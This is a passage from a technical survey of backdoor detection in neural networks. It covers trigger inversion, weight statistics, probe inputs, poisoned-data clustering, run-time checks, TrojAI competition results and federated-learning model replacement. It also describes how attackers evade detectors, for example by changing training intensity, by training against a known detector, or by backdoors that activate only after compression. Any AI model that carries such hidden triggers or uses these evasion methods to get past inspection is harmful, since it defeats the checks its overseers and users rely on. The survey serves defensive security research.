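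The K-Arm method treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must keep deciding which slot machine to play next. It first runs every search for two short rounds, then continues one search at a time. It picks that search at random 30% of the time and otherwise picks the one with the highest score. A search scores well if its patch has been shrinking quickly or is already small. Searches for clean labels tend to stall, which gives the search for the true target a chance to score higher.

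K-Arm also rules out unlikely target labels before it starts. An attacker usually poisons ordinary pictures of many classes, so the model learns a weak association between their normal features and the target label. The target label then tends to score fairly high even on clean images. K-Arm ignores labels that score lower, which cuts the number of ImageNet candidates from 1,000 to 20.

K-Arm runs the search in both directions to tell backdoors from natural features. If a model represents cats and dogs similarly, small patches can change its prediction from cat to dog and from dog to cat. A backdoor from one class to another usually works in only one direction, and reversing it takes a much larger patch. On models from TrojAI, a US government competition for backdoor detectors, this check raised average accuracy from 78% to 89%. On 13 ImageNet models, six with backdoors affecting a single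 source class, the full method made no mistakes and took about an hour per model, compared with two weeks for Neural Cleanse.

An attacker who knows about these steps can train a model to evade them. When Shen and colleagues lowered the target label's score on clean images during training, the detection rate fell from 100% to 40% across ten CIFAR-10 models, but the models' main-task accuracy also fell from 80% to 65.5%. An attacker could presumably also defeat the symmetry check by planting a second backdoor in the opposite direction, which might reduce accuracy less.

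### Triggers that are not patches

All the searches described so far look mainly for a patch, although ABS has a separate setting for image filters. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters. For each of five types of backdoor, it tested several detectors on 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones. Two of the triggers were Instagram filters, which change the look of the whole picture. Another, WaNet, warps the image so slightly that people can hardly tell. The table gives the percentage of models classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

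| Detector | Patch, any source class | Patch, one source class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88 | 53 | 55 | 45 | 65 |
| ABS, patch setting | 93 | 83 | 68 | 58 | 65 |
| ABS, filter setting | 80 | 58 | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| BEAGLE | 98 | 90 | 93 | 88 | 95 |

With 40 models per column, small differences mean little, but Neural Cleanse was clearly useful only for the patches it was designed to find. Its penalty on mask size makes it less effective against other triggers. WaNet changes pixels all over the image, so the smallest patch that imitates it is about as large as a natural feature of the target class, and the outlier test does not flag it. In its filter setting, ABS looks for one linear formula that transforms the whole image, which describes the Nashville filter well but not the Toaster filter.

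Cheng and colleagues trace the problem to gradient descent, which moves step by step towards whatever lowers the loss. Genuine images of the target class occupy a large region of the space of possible inputs, while triggered images may occupy a small, isolated one. Starting from a clean image, the search usually reaches the large region and produces features of the target class, such as wings or antlers. A penalty on mask size steers the search towards the small region if the trigger is a patch, but may steer it away if the trigger is a filter. Many detectors run a separate search for each known type of trigger, but this only works if the attacker used one of those types.

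Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, widened the search by letting it choose how to represent the image. They define a triggered image as

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x) + m\cdot t\big)$$

where $\phi$ converts the image into another representation, $m$ and $t$ are the mask and pattern in that representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts the result back into pixels. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. For other choices of $\phi$, a small change in the new representation can alter every pixel, as a filter does. UNICORN uses two neural networks to learn $\phi$ and its inverse during the search.

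That much freedom would let the search turn any image into a picture of the target class. UNICORN therefore requires the two conversions to cancel out, the mask to stay small and the triggered image to look like the original. It also requires that the part of the network's internal activity that responds to the trigger still produces the target label when the rest comes from a different image. Without this last condition, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers fell from about 94% to 65%. On CIFAR-10, UNICORN's triggers succeeded on almost 100% of images for WaNet, compared with 62% for Neural Cleanse's, and on 95% to 98% for three filters, compared with 64% to 74%. These figures come from models already known to contain backdoors, so they don't show that UNICORN would find no trigger in a clean model.

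BEAGLE narrows the search using examples of past attacks. For each known backdoored model, Cheng and colleagues assume that the defender has ten triggered images and a set of clean ones. BEAGLE separates each triggered image into a clean picture and a trigger, using an image generator to fill in what the trigger had hidden or altered. It then groups similar triggers and records how much they vary. For patch triggers from 20 TrojAI models, the average size was about 1,317 pixels. When BEAGLE searches a new model for the same kind of backdoor, it does not penalise trigger sizes between 1,033 and 1,600 pixels, but steeply penalises sizes outside that range. It represents filters and warping with numbers that describe how each pixel depends on its neighbours, and limits those numbers in the same way.

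Adding this guidance to ABS raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 models with WaNet backdoors from 58% to 93%. But it also made clean models look more suspicious, raising the average success rate of the triggers found in them from 20% to 80%, not far below the 94% for backdoored models. A threshold of 88% still separated most clean models from backdoored ones, but a more flexible search evidently leaves less room for error. The past attacks in this experiment included every type of backdoor that BEAGLE was tested on, so the result does not show how it would handle a new type.

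All of these methods would have difficulty with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' green-car backdoor, which needs no added pattern. A search for changes that make the model classify cars as birds might find green paint, but it could just as easily find feathers, which would also work on a clean model.

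## Can a backdoor be recognised without finding its trigger?

A detector can look for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger or using trigger inversion, because planting a backdoor also changes the model's weights, its internal activity and its answers to inputs without the trigger. The detector must distinguish these changes from normal variation, and most methods learn to do this from either a collection of other backdoored models or the poisoned data.

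### Statistics of the weights

The simplest detectors examine a model's weights without running it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the TrojAI programme, describes several. One team summarised each layer by numbers such as the smallest, largest and mean weight, the standard deviation of the weights, and the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. The team then used models labelled clean or backdoored to train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to recognise a backdoor from combinations of these numbers.

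Reordering a layer's hidden units, and the next layer's weights to match, doesn't change what a network computes. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have the same weights in different positions, which is a problem for methods that use raw weights. The mean, the largest weight and the singular values avoid this problem because they don't depend on the order.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The team's AUC was at least 0.95 in five of seven TrojAI rounds, which included malware classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. It was only 0.75 for object detectors and 0.72 in the last malware round. In that malware round, the detector was so often confidently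 wrong that its probabilities would have scored better if it had answered 50% every time.

A second team gave the raw weights to a linear classifier. On digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, its AUC was 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Sorting the weights in each layer by value before comparing models raised this to 0.87. But sorting discards each weight's position, and that information is useful when all the models come from the same pretrained network and their units already line up. In one such group, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

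A third method can work without a collection of labelled models. If a trigger works on any image, the network has to map features of every class to the target label, so large positive weights accumulate in the final layer's row for that label. The defender adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme sum and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the sums. If nine labels have sums from 4 to 5 and the tenth has 9, the gap is 4, the range is 5 and the ratio is 0.8. The method assumes that the units feeding the final layer never output negative values, which is true of most common networks. But normal variation differs between architectures, so known clean and backdoored models still help in setting the ratio above which a model is flagged.

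Weight analysis is fast and needs no input data, but it gives the defender only a probability that the model has a backdoor. Trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger that the defender can test.

### Answers to probe inputs

A detector can also judge a model by its answers to a few carefully chosen inputs. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained between 1,000 and 2,000 image classifiers for each experiment, half of them with backdoors. They then optimised up to ten probe images together with a classifier that reads the networks' answers:

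$$\min_{z,\,h}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\Big(h\big(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)\big),\,c_n\Big)+\lambda\sum_{m=1}^{M}R(z_m)$$

Here $f_n$ is the $n$th example network, $c_n$ records whether it has a backdoor, and $z_1$ to $z_M$ are the probe images. The classifier $h$ takes as input the network's scores for every label on every probe image, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when $h$ misclassifies a network. $R$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Gradient descent adjusts the images and the classifier together, so the images are optimised to separate backdoored networks from clean ones.

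With ten probe images, the AUC was 1.00 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 0.90 or 0.96 on traffic signs depending on the architecture, and 0.92 on a 200-class photograph collection. Ten images of random noise gave an AUC between 0.54 and 0.59 on everything except the digits, so the optimisation mattered. Testing a traffic-sign model took about 20 milliseconds, compared with half an hour for trigger inversion that tried every pair of labels. Kolouri and colleagues think each probe image comes to contain pieces of many possible triggers, so a backdoored network responds to at least one of them.

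The test networks had different triggers from the training networks, but all the triggers were small patches. Even a change in patch size had some effect on detection. Probes trained on traffic-sign networks with 7-by-7-pixel triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5-by-5 triggers, and probes trained on the 5-by-5 networks had an AUC of 0.80 on the 7-by-7 ones.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, tried to cover more kinds of trigger. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), also optimises probe inputs and a classifier together, but the defender trains the example networks on a small clean dataset. For each backdoored example, the defender randomly chooses the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, as well as the target label and the share of the data to poison. In the experiments, the defender had a dataset 2%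 the size of the original training set and trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks.

These example networks can be much less accurate than the models under inspection. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the attacker's models, yet the classifier's AUC was 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for patterns blended into the whole image. Across images, speech, electricity records and film reviews, its average AUC was 0.97 with ten probes. The classifier also detected a kind of backdoor absent from its training data, in which the trigger shifts each class to the next one instead of sending every input to a single target. Its AUC on these backdoors was at least 0.98, while Neural Cleanse, which looks for one unusual label, performed close to chance.

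Training the example networks took about 14 hours for handwritten digits, and checking each new model then took less than three milliseconds. This suits a marketplace checking many models for the same task better than a company checking one. The defender also needs backdoored networks among the examples. When Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on clean networks alone, its AUC was above 0.99 for one attack on electricity records but no better than guessing for blended patterns on digits and for film reviews.

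Both methods need only the model's outputs, so a company could use them on a model it can query but not download. However, all the triggers in the two studies were patterns, sounds or words that the attacker adds to an input, so neither study shows that the detectors would recognise a semantic backdoor, such as one triggered by green cars.

An attacker who has the probes and the classifier can defeat both by penalising the detector's suspicion score during training, as in constrain-and-scale. In the MNTD experiments, this always worked, with almost no loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues responded by giving the classifier secret random weights and optimising only the probes. Against attackers who had trained with a different random classifier, the detector's AUC averaged about 0.89, though it was only 0.76 for blended patterns on CIFAR-10. The defender has to draw new random weights whenever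 the old ones might have leaked.

### Traces of poisoned training data

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that a backdoored network classifies a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker the same way, but for different reasons. The network recognises features of speed-limit signs in the first, and features of stop signs and the sticker in the second, so the two should produce different activity in the last hidden layer.

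The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then runs all the data through it again and records the last hidden layer's activity for each example. They group the examples by label, compress each record to about ten numbers, and split each group in two with $k$-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The algorithm always produces two clusters, even in clean data, so the defender has to decide whether each split indicates a backdoor.

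Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide whether a cluster is poisoned. Poisoned data usually form a small, distinct cluster, so the defender can compare the clusters' sizes or measure how well separated they are. Neither method is completely reliable, since some clean classes split 30 to 70. The third method, which worked best, is to train a new network without one cluster and see how it classifies the omitted examples. For images labelled as handwritten zeros, the new network assigned 90% of a poisoned cluster to the class the attacker had taken the images from, and 1% to zero. It classified 96% of a clean cluster as zeros.

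When a tenth of each class was poisoned, feature clustering separated poisoned digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". Unlike most detectors, it needs no clean reference data. But Guo and colleagues note that it can fail with subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

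Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, had success with single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 by looking for one direction instead of two clusters. For all the examples with a given label, the defender records the activity of a late layer, $\mathcal{R}(x_i)$, and subtracts the mean, $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$. They then find the direction $v$ in which these centred records vary most, called the top singular direction. Each example's score is its squared projection on that direction:

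$$\tau_i = \big((\mathcal{R}(x_i)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}})\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the network again from scratch.

This works because the poisoned examples create the direction $v$ along which they stand out. Among CIFAR-10 images labelled "cat", the top singular value, which measures the spread along $v$, was 1,017. Adding poisoned images of cars raised it to 1,884, but raised the second singular value only from 892 to 1,031. Without the poisoned examples, $v$ would be the main way pictures of cats differ, and a high score would indicate only an unusual cat. A defender who has a backdoored model and only clean data therefore can't use the method, however many clean images they have.

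The signal also depends on how many poisoned examples there are. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the mean records of the clean and poisoned examples, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. If the share is 5%, the means have to be about 11$\sigma$ apart. If it is 1%, they have to be more than 24$\sigma$ apart. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the proof no longer guarantees it. An attacker may not need many examples. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports 100% attack success on models of program code with only 1% of the data poisoned.

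In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 250 poisoned images were enough to make the model misclassify about 90% of triggered images. Removing suspect images and retraining brought the rate to within one percentage point of a clean model's. The defender must assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples and then remove one and a half times that number from every label. With a limit of 250, that is 3,750 images across the ten labels, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

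An attacker can also make the poisoned examples resemble the target class in the network's internal representations. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the defence was given the poisoned class, which had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and it flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 17, so for those pairs the defence did worse than random selection.

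Activation clustering and spectral signatures both did much worse when Xu and colleagues adapted them to assess whole models. Depending on the task, activation clustering had an AUC between 0.56 and 0.93, and spectral signatures ranged from no better than guessing to 0.96. This may be partly because the attacks poisoned between 5% and 50% of the dataset. With ten equal classes, adding more than about 10% makes poisoned examples the majority under the target label, but both methods are designed for cases where they are the minority.

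### Watching inputs at run time

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, test each input as it arrives instead of inspecting the model. The defender makes several copies of the input, blends each with a different image and runs the model on the blends. The model may classify a stop sign differently depending on the picture blended with it, so the predictions for an ordinary input vary. If the input contains a strong trigger, the model may keep predicting the target label whatever the other image shows. The defender measures the variation by entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the same answer every time and highest when all answers are equally likely. Unusually low entropy indicates a trigger.

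STRIP needs only the model's outputs and some clean images to blend with each input, not the training data. When it catches a triggered input, the defender has a real example to examine. But it cannot detect a backdoor before somebody uses the trigger, and it has to run the model several times for every input it checks.

STRIP also relies on the trigger surviving blending and producing the same prediction on any image. If the trigger shifts each class to the next one, the prediction still depends on the rest of the image, so it varies as it would for an ordinary input. When Xu and colleagues adapted STRIP to judge whole models, its AUC against patches with a single target was about 0.85 on both digits and CIFAR-10. Against backdoors that shift every class, it fell to 0.63 on digits and was no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. STRIP would probably also struggle with a backdoor triggered by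 green cars, since blending may hide the colour that activates it.

### What each method needs

The table is partly based on a comparison by Xu and colleagues.

| Method | Access to the model | Data needed | Kind of trigger assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion (Neural Cleanse) | Weights | Clean inputs | Small patch, few target labels |
| Weight statistics | Weights | Labelled clean and backdoored models | Leaves similar traces to those in the example models |
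| Universal Litmus Patterns | Outputs | Labelled clean and backdoored models | Similar to those in the example models |
| MNTD | Outputs | Clean inputs for training example models | Roughly similar to the randomly generated ones |
| Activation clustering | Internal activity | Training data, including the poisoned examples | Any size, if poisoned examples form a separate cluster |
| Spectral signatures | Internal activity | Training data, including the poisoned examples, and a limit on their number | Any size, if it shifts internal activity strongly |
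| STRIP | Outputs | Clean inputs for blending, and the triggered input when it arrives | Survives blending and gives one answer on any input |

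## How reliable are these detectors on finished models?

Most results come from the detectors' inventors, who chose the models and triggers for their own tests. TrojAI, the US government competition for backdoor detectors, provides better evidence because teams had to submit their detectors for testing on models they could not see. The best detectors usually distinguished backdoored models from clean ones, so detectors can work on finished models, the setting they were designed for. But the backdoored models in each round of the competition had much in common, and detectors can do far worse when an attacker trains a model differently.

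### Testing on hidden models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, designed its TrojAI programme for a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot see how the seller trained it. According to Reese and colleagues, the test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The test rounds began in 2020 with image classifiers and later included text models, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware classifiers and language models with up to 9 billion weights.

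In each round, the test team released some models with labels so competing teams could build and tune their detectors. It kept others on a server at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran the submitted detectors without network access and posted their scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they might have tuned a detector to the hidden models by trial and error. In most rounds, the test team kept a third set in reserve to check for this.

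The test team also had to make sure that detectors were finding backdoors and not just badly trained models. It made the models as accurate as possible and trained them to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable. In at least some rounds, it also excluded models whose backdoors did not work reliably. These precautions make the scores easier to interpret, but a company that downloads a model from the internet cannot assume that anyone took them.

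The leaderboard originally ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at telling backdoored models from clean ones. The programme later switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

### What the scores show

The table gives the best AUC listed for trigger inversion in selected rounds, alongside the best from two teams that used weight statistics.

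| Round | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Weight statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
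| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger. Its best AUC was at least 0.91 in 15 of the 17 rounds they list. However, the programme had 24 detection rounds, and the list may leave out some in which trigger inversion did badly. Results also varied between teams. In the February 2021 round, three teams using some form of trigger inversion scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

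Weight statistics did about as well on the small agents and malware classifiers but worse on object detectors and image classifiers. In an experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection became less accurate as the models grew. One explanation is that a large network has more weights than its task needs, so a backdoor can consist of many small changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. But the detector also has more features to learn from in larger models and so needs more labelled examples, which means the experiment does not show that size alone is responsible.

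The way the test team trained its models may also have made weight analysis look weaker in the comparison than it would be on modified copies of well-known models. The team started from random weights whenever it could, which gave even clean models very different weights. If an attacker instead modifies a published model, a defender who has the original can examine just the difference between the two. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection by weight analysis significantly easier.

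The perfect score for language models needs particular caution because it comes from only 12 test models, and their backdoors used fixed sentences as triggers and outputs. In the same final report, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. Their warning concerns subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, so it doesn't contradict the score.

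As with malicious updates, false alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Half the models in the competition had a backdoor, but if only one model in a public collection of 1,000 had one, a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would raise about 100 false alarms.

Reese and colleagues also tried TrojAI methods on models from public repositories. They found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, but without knowing which models had backdoors, nobody can tell how many the detectors missed.

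### Moving to a new round

The competing teams always had some labelled models from the round they were working on. To see how detectors perform without such examples, the test team ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones, so experience with more rounds seems to have helped. But none of that team's December detectors did well on the February models. This result is more relevant to a defender, who has to detect future attacks using examples of past ones.

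These rounds all involved image classifiers. The test team could not run the same detectors on text models, because each detector was built for one type of model and task. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked in one domain often failed in another, and that adapting them took significant work.

Some detectors also overfitted to the models released with labels. In the February 2021 round, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the released models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the released models and better on the hidden ones. The submissions that the test team examined did not score significantly better on the main test set than on the reserve set, so the teams that made them do not seem to have gained much from repeated attempts.

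Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, which suggests that the teams' detectors made different mistakes. However, the improvement did not always carry over to the reserve models.

### Weaknesses nobody planted

A clean model can have a weakness that works much like a backdoor. If nearly all the cows in its training data stand on grass, a model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass. Adding grass to a picture of something else might then make the model answer "cow". Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans.

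Trigger inversion can raise a false alarm by finding a natural trojan, like the antler that Neural Cleanse produced for a clean deer class. False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, even though the test team tried to make the clean models accurate and robust. Teams added filters to remove these false alarms, many of which turned out to be ordinary misclassifications. Some were associated with the amount of adversarial training a clean model received.

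Whether a natural trojan should count as a false alarm depends on why someone is inspecting the model. A buyer worried about strangers controlling the model's answers would want to know about it, since an attacker may be able to exploit it like a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that some TrojAI methods could help find and fix such flaws. But identifying a malicious participant in federated learning requires evidence that somebody planted the weakness, and a working trigger alone does not prove that.

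### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI's rules favoured reliable backdoors, but an attacker may not need a reliable one. A trigger that works one time in three may be enough if many people use the model or one person uses it repeatedly. The test team examined whether detectors tuned on reliable backdoors would also find weaker ones in models that had failed to qualify for two of the rounds.

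In the first experiment, the models answered questions about a text. To qualify, a backdoored model had to score at least 0.75 for giving the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The researchers tested every detector submitted by March 2024 on the rejected models and the original clean ones. The median AUC fell by less than 0.05, so most detectors found the weak backdoors almost as easily as the strong ones.

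The results were less encouraging for language models, whose triggers had to work more than 95% of the time to qualify. Four teams had an AUC of 1.00 on the original test models. On 12 models whose triggers all fell below the 95% limit, their detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for the exact scores to mean much, but perfect scores on the original models clearly did not guarantee good results on weaker backdoors.

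Natural objects may make weaker triggers than artificial patterns. A separate competition tested methods that help people understand what triggers a backdoor, using 16 backdoors in image classification. Four stickers, such as a smiley face, worked as triggers on 92% to 98% of images, while eight natural objects, including a fork and a sandwich, worked on 18% to 43%.

TrojAI's test teams entered a method called FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger, describes it in words and redraws it with an image generator. Survey participants then chose what the picture showed from eight options. 85% correctly identified the fork and 88% the sandwich, but only 3% identified the apple. A search can therefore sometimes recover a recognisable natural trigger, but the competitors already knew about these three backdoors, so the result is not evidence that they would have found them in an unfamiliar model.

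### Changing how intensely the backdoor is trained

An attacker may be able to evade detection by changing a few ordinary training settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied the share of poisoned data, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, which together determine how intensely a model learns from the poisoned examples. TrojAI's language models were trained with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00004, on data that was 1% to 10% poisoned. Yan and colleagues argue that such typical settings are chosen to produce effective backdoors efficiently, whereas a real attacker would care more about avoiding detection.

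They tested two trigger-inversion methods for text, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier trained on weight statistics. On 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's January 2022 round, the three detectors identified between 69% and 81% of backdoored models and between 83% and 100% of clean ones. The researchers then trained their own backdoored versions of RoBERTa-base, a language model often adapted for classification, on film reviews and on hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure. They trained each kind of backdoor in three ways:

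| Training | Poisoned data | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Attack success rate reached 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Attack success rate reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes |

In 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. In some of the other six combinations, the detection rate could hardly fall further, because PICCOLO found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in the film-review models.

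Conservative and aggressive training hide a backdoor from trigger inversion in different ways. In one example, the true trigger's loss for the target label was about 0.6 after moderate training but about 5.0 after conservative training. The search could still reach the true trigger, but the high loss would make it look like a poor candidate.

After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs, so gradient descent has almost no signal to follow over a large area around the trigger. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further from those of a clean model, but the weight classifier did not recognise these larger changes because it was trained on models with typical settings.

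The experiments covered only one language model and two datasets, and the main results measure detection only on backdoored models, not false alarms on clean ones. But Reese and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analyzed many TrojAI detectors. The detectors generally worked well despite changes in model architecture and source dataset, but were extremely sensitive to learning rates and the number of training passes.

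Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on backdoors of different intensities. They did not test this, and an attacker could respond with settings outside the new range. In federated learning, an attacker who controls a participant can choose these settings freely, as the attacker in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' paper did with the learning rate.

An attacker can also train the model to evade a particular detector, as Xu and colleagues showed with MNTD. Yan and colleagues describe other attacks that limit the size of the trigger or penalise differences between the outputs of the backdoored model and a clean one. Another method makes the backdoor more sensitive to small changes in the trigger, which interferes with the search much as aggressive training does.

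### Backdoors that appear after inspection

An attacker can also avoid detection by keeping the backdoor inactive until after inspection. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) considers a public repository that checks each model before publishing it. A developer downloads a checked model and compresses it to run on a phone. The backdoor works in the compressed model, although it did not work in the version the repository checked.

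One form of compression, called quantisation, stores each weight with less precision, typically 8 bits instead of 32. It divides a weight $X$ by a scale factor $s$, rounds the result to a whole number and adds an offset $z$:

$$Q(X) = \text{round}\left(\frac{X}{s}\right) + z$$

The phone recovers an approximate weight by subtracting $z$ and multiplying by $s$. If $s$ is 0.1 and $z$ is 0, a weight of 0.149 becomes 0.1, while a weight of 0.151 becomes 0.2. Real systems usually use much smaller steps, but rounding still changes many weights slightly. The attacker simulates the rounding during training so that the model behaves normally at full precision but responds to the trigger once its weights are rounded. The researchers built a similar attack for pruning, which compresses a model by deleting connections that seem unimportant.

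After compression, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most settings, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Before compression, neither Neural Cleanse nor MNTD was likely to detect the models, even though the triggers were small enough that Neural Cleanse would normally work. The attacker did not need to know exactly which images the developer would use to set the scale for rounding. For pruning, however, the researchers assumed the attacker knew which tool and basic method the developer would use.

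This is stronger evidence of a flawed inspection procedure than of weak detectors, because the backdoor was not active in the model they examined. Tian and colleagues recommend testing the model in the form people will use, which here is the compressed one. The same advice applies to another attack they describe, in which the backdoor becomes active only after a developer retrains the model for a new task. It would also apply to a federated server that inspected the global model at full precision while phones ran a compressed copy.

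## What changes when the suspect is a participant's update?

The detectors described so far examine a finished model that has been handed over. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give three reasons why a federated server cannot use them. First, detectors need the training data or the trained model, and federated learning keeps both confidential. Second, Neural Cleanse and STRIP detect only pixel patterns, and Neural Cleanse also needs a classifier with few labels, whereas their attack plants semantic backdoors in a model with 50,000 labels. Third, an attacker who knows the detector can evade it, even on a finished model. These reasons are independent, and some are much stronger than others.

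### What confidentiality rules out

Confidentiality rules out activation clustering and spectral signatures, because both search the training data for poisoned examples, and in federated learning those examples are on the attacker's device. The server could ask participants to search their own data, but only the attacker would have poisoned examples to find and would not report them.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a participant's update leaks information about that participant's data, which is why newer versions of federated learning use secure aggregation. This prevents the server from running a detector on individual updates. Without secure aggregation, the lack of encryption already exposes every update, and everything it leaks, to the server, so running Neural Cleanse on one reveals little more about the participant.

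The server already holds the global model, so confidentiality doesn't prevent the server from inspecting it. But a detector could still breach privacy through what it does with the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues raise this objection to DeepInspect, which tries to reconstruct training data from the model's weights. The objection doesn't apply to a search for small patches.

### Undoing the scaling

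A server that sees individual submissions still has to decide which network to test. In a model-replacement attack, the attacker wants people to use a backdoored model $X$ but submits a version in which every weight has moved $\gamma$ times as far from the global model as it has in $X$. Networks are not linear, so making the change a hundred times as large doesn't simply make the backdoor a hundred times as strong, and it may damage everything else the model does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that scaling can lower the submitted model's main-task accuracy. A trigger search on the submitted model might find tiny patches for every label or for none, and either result would reveal little about $X$.

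The server can recover $X$ by reversing the attacker's calculation:

$$X = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\,(\tilde{L} - G)$$

The server knows every term on the right-hand side because it sent out $G$, received $\tilde{L}$, and uses $n$ and $\eta$ for averaging. In the earlier example, where the global weight was 0.50 and the attacker submitted 3.50, the recovered value is $0.50 + 3.00/100 = 0.53$.

The server can apply the formula without knowing the attacker's scaling factor, because the result is always the global model that would follow if nobody else changed anything in that round. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that honest updates did not cancel out in their experiments, so their attacker used various factors below the one needed for full replacement. An attacker who scales by 50 instead of 100 halves the change the server can inspect,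 but also halves their own contribution to the average.

Rescaling should also reduce false alarms. An honest participant may submit a model that does no better than guessing, but adding a hundredth of the update barely changes the global model $G$, so the rescaled version behaves almost normally. The server would also have to test $G$, because a backdoor already in it would appear in everyone's rescaled submission.

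This approach fails against an attacker who sends unscaled updates over many rounds, since dividing each one by 100 leaves almost nothing to detect. The server would have to test those submissions undivided, along with all the badly trained honest ones. The approach also has trouble when one attacker controls several of the selected participants. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, these participants split the malicious update into parts that added up to a single backdoored model. With five of them, each rescaled submission would move only a fifth of the way from $G$ to $X$, which may be too little for the backdoor to work. Testing every group of five among 100 submissions would take more than 75 million tests. Averaging combines the parts, so a single test of the new global model would cover them all.

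### Testing the global model

After averaging, the server can run a detector on the complete network, even if secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, observe that defences based on the aggregate or the model's behaviour are less exposed to attackers who coordinate updates so that each looks harmless.

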